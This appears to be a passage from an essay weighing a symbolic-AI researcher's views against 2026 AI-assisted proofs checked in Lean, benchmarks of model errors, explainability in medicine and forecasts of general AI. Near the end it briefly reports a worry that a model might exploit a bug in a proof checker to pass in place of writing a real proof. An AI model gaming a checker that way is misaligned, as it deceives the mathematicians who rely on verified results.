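The view that neural networks do not reason has fared worst. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson states it informally in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): there are about as many primes up to n as there would be if each integer x were prime with probability 1/ln x, and the difference is never much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130, which is well under √n = 1,000.

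Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over a period of months, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relates. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only code, about 17 million lines of it, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

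1. Experts had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Two weeks earlier a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits (0 or 1) and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

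f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, and bit 3 has 0.01. The theorem guarantees that, for any number of bits, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit and soon predict the value closely. In the example, reading bit 4 alone cuts the variance from 0.0725 to 0.01. The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

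PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean verified it. The proof builds on the ideas of several mathematicians. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he does not know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model.

A Lean proof applies rules to stated facts, which is how Igor Sokolov described reasoning. Lean's checkers do not choose which rule to apply next, and Sokolov knew only rules of thumb for that step. Claude made many of those choices, so a neural network did the part of reasoning for which the knowledge-based tradition had no good general method. One can still claim that the network only does arithmetic and that all the reasoning is in its output, but this version of the claim no longer predicts anything that a network will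 fail to prove.

Marcus objects that Claude could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge's guidance was essential. His objection matters for how independent the model was, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model did not reason. Guidance on this scale is also not always necessary. In October OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results. According to reporting that Torres summarises, most of them came from a single prompt.

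### Understanding

Sokolov complained that statistical methods ignore the linguistic nature of text. If that were a serious handicap, the best models should make many of their elementary mistakes on text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found that most of these mistakes were outside text.

Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 20 categories. The Google researchers chose questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to answer and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in groups of four similar questions, so the researchers could test whether a model that answers one correctly can also answer the others.

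| Measure, for the five best of 18 models | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| Correct every time, across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |
| Correct at least once within each family | 100% |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

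Random errors would account for most of the drop from about 97% to 85.8%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Together with the last row of the table, this suggests that the best models can do every kind of task in the benchmark, but not reliably. For weaker models, the gap between the last two rows reached 80 percentage points.

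The wording of a question also affects whether models answer it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put the same questions to models in several formulations. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the median model gave a correct answer to at least one other wording of 64% of the questions it had originally failed, and a wrong answer to at least one other wording of 18% of those it had originally got right. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has a concept.

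*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles that they had to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. Misperception caused 57.1% of failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. On tasks that required mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of 63 failures began with the model misreading the picture, so it did not have the right object to transform.

The models are weakest at making roughly the connection that Osipov meant the image component of his signs to supply. His group left that component empty in its planning experiments, so the experiments offer no better method of making it.

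All these tests measure how often and how consistently a model gives the right answer. Whether the model understands depends partly on what "understands" means. If it means using words correctly across many situations, the scores are evidence of understanding, and on text they are now strong evidence. Some people think understanding also requires experience, or a particular kind of link between words and things, so a model could score well without it. They may be right, but no benchmark result can support or refute their view.

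### Explanation

In Osipov's tradition, an explanation is the derivation of the answer. The Riemann proof is an extreme test of this idea because it is a complete derivation that nobody yet understands. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out that a machine can check a formal proof whether or not anyone understands it. They argue that mathematicians also want proofs to contain ideas they can grasp and share. Aaronson expects it to take years to extract such ideas from Alpöge's code.

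A derivation is therefore not enough to explain a conclusion. Osipov's diagnostic programs could rely on derivations because a doctor could quickly read the few rules involved. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is closer to that case, although it too was found by a neural network. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford worked through it and wrote a shorter exposition within weeks. Whether people can follow a proof depends much more on its length and structure than on whether a neural network found it.

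Neither proof shows why the model tried one step and not another. This hardly matters in mathematics, where the proof can be checked without knowing that, but it matters in medicine, where no checker can certify a diagnosis. A language model may write out good reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, but the same weights produce both the reasons and the diagnosis, and nothing in the design ensures that the two agree. In the expert system, deleting the shadow on the X-ray disables a rule and changes the conclusion. If a doctor deletes the sentence about the shadow from a language model's written reasons, the model may still answer "pneumonia", which would suggest that the answer did not depend on that sentence.

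So the claim that neural networks cannot explain their answers is too strong, but the worry behind it remains, including among Osipov's colleagues. Boris Kobrinskii, who wrote with Osipov on medical systems, discusses explainability, the validation of finished systems and ChatGPT's fabrications as problems of trust (Kobrinskii (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence technologies*). This is Kobrinskii's own view and isn't evidence of what Osipov thought.

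### What his students built

Osipov's students have moved far towards neural networks. In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Alexander Panov, Alexey Kovalev and Anfisa Chuganskaya presented a paper on using large language models to approximate the significance of a sign, meaning the group's accepted uses of an object. Kovalev and Panov also published an article that year on using such models in embodied AI, the study of robots and other agents that act in an environment. Grigoriev and colleagues cite both papers as the newest branch of work on the sign-based model but report no experimental results from either.

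The choice of component makes sense because significances are the part of a sign most likely to appear in ordinary text. A language model trained on millions of documents can suggest taking a cup off a book before moving the book. Those documents don't contain what this robot's camera sees, or whether its gripper is empty, which the personal meaning depends on.

Other work by the group divides the work in a similar way. In one method for finding a path across a grid, a trained neural network estimates which routes look promising, and a conventional search algorithm uses those estimates. This makes the search more efficient, and it is still guaranteed to find a path if one exists. In their work on text, the students combined Osipov's semantic networks with vector representations, which are lists of numbers assigned to words or passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They have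 used the semantic networks to detect plagiarism across languages and classify patents.

Panov, who did his first doctorate under Osipov, now heads a laboratory at the Moscow research institute AIRI. According to Startup Village, he defended a higher doctorate in November 2024 on "neurosymbolic", or hybrid, learning and planning. The MIPT Center for Cognitive Modeling, which Osipov founded, still lists agents that set and change their own goals among its aims.

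Grigoriev and colleagues conclude that the sign-based model was ahead of its time, partly because it treats language as a "generator of hypotheses". They are Osipov's students and co-authors, writing in his memory, and the two papers of 2022 are weak evidence for this conclusion. But the phrase describes fairly well how mathematicians now use language models.

### Models that propose and programs that check

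The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine open problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The model can guess freely because a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

The checker has to be trustworthy, and Lean's developers put considerable work into this. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof must pass through a small program called the kernel, and that the developers advise people to run other checkers as well, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs. Some people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner, a Lean developer, had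 not seen a model try this without being told to. He wrote one of the formally verified checkers that the community then used on the Riemann proof.

The table compares this arrangement with the systems of Osipov's school.

| System | Main source of knowledge | What chooses the next step | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osipov's diagnostic programs | Experts' answers | Rules from those answers | The doctor |
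| Planner with signs | Hand-written descriptions of objects and actions | Links between signs, rules of thumb | Conditions and effects of each action |
| Students' path-finder | Training examples and a map | Search with a neural network's estimates | The search algorithm |
| Claude with Lean | Training data, plus Mathlib | The language model, with human guidance | Lean's kernel and other checkers |

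The pairing with Lean supports the general idea of a hybrid system. According to Aaronson, as of the day of the Riemann announcement, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. Lean, the symbolic part, checks the proofs, which the neural part cannot yet do reliably for itself.

It gives less support to the kind of system Osipov built, because here the model learns most of its knowledge from data and finds the inferences, while the explicit rules mainly catch its mistakes. Mathlib is an important exception, but neural networks can now write this kind of explicit knowledge too. Alpöge's proof has roughly eight times as many lines as Mathlib, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Osipov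 spent much of his career on the bottleneck of getting explicit knowledge into programs, and a neural network has now eased it in at least one field.

Mathematics is an unusually convenient field because mathematicians can state a theorem precisely and have a program check the proof. Medicine, one of Osipov's main subjects, has no such test. A rule-based checker for diagnoses would need the medical rules that made expert systems expensive, and it would be only as good as those rules. The most successful hybrid of 2026 therefore leaves his original problem largely unsolved.

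### General AI

The view associated with Osipov is that general AI is not near, because each existing method solves a limited kind of problem.

The premise has weakened, since a single language model can now write code, translate, answer questions about pictures and help prove theorems. Sceptical forecasts have also done badly in mathematics. Williams reports two about the Millennium problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. After OpenAI solved one in September 2026, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, might come in 2050. Because these forecasts concern mathematics, their failure does not show when general AI will arrive,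 but it is a reason to doubt confident claims that it is far off.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI, which could lead to rapid and dangerous progress.

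Marcus replies that the proof is no sign of general AI, because general AI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when IBM's computer made impressive use of brute force that did not carry over to much else. The comparison is strained, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general model. His better argument is that Lean and Mathlib are specific to mathematics and have no equivalent in biology, business or robotics.

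Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree that AI advances fastest where a program can test the answer. They disagree about how far this progress will spread. If AI research is testable enough for models to speed it up, they could help produce systems that also handle subjects where no program can check the answer. If the research depends more on judging which questions are worth pursuing, models may keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding, to use Williams's example.
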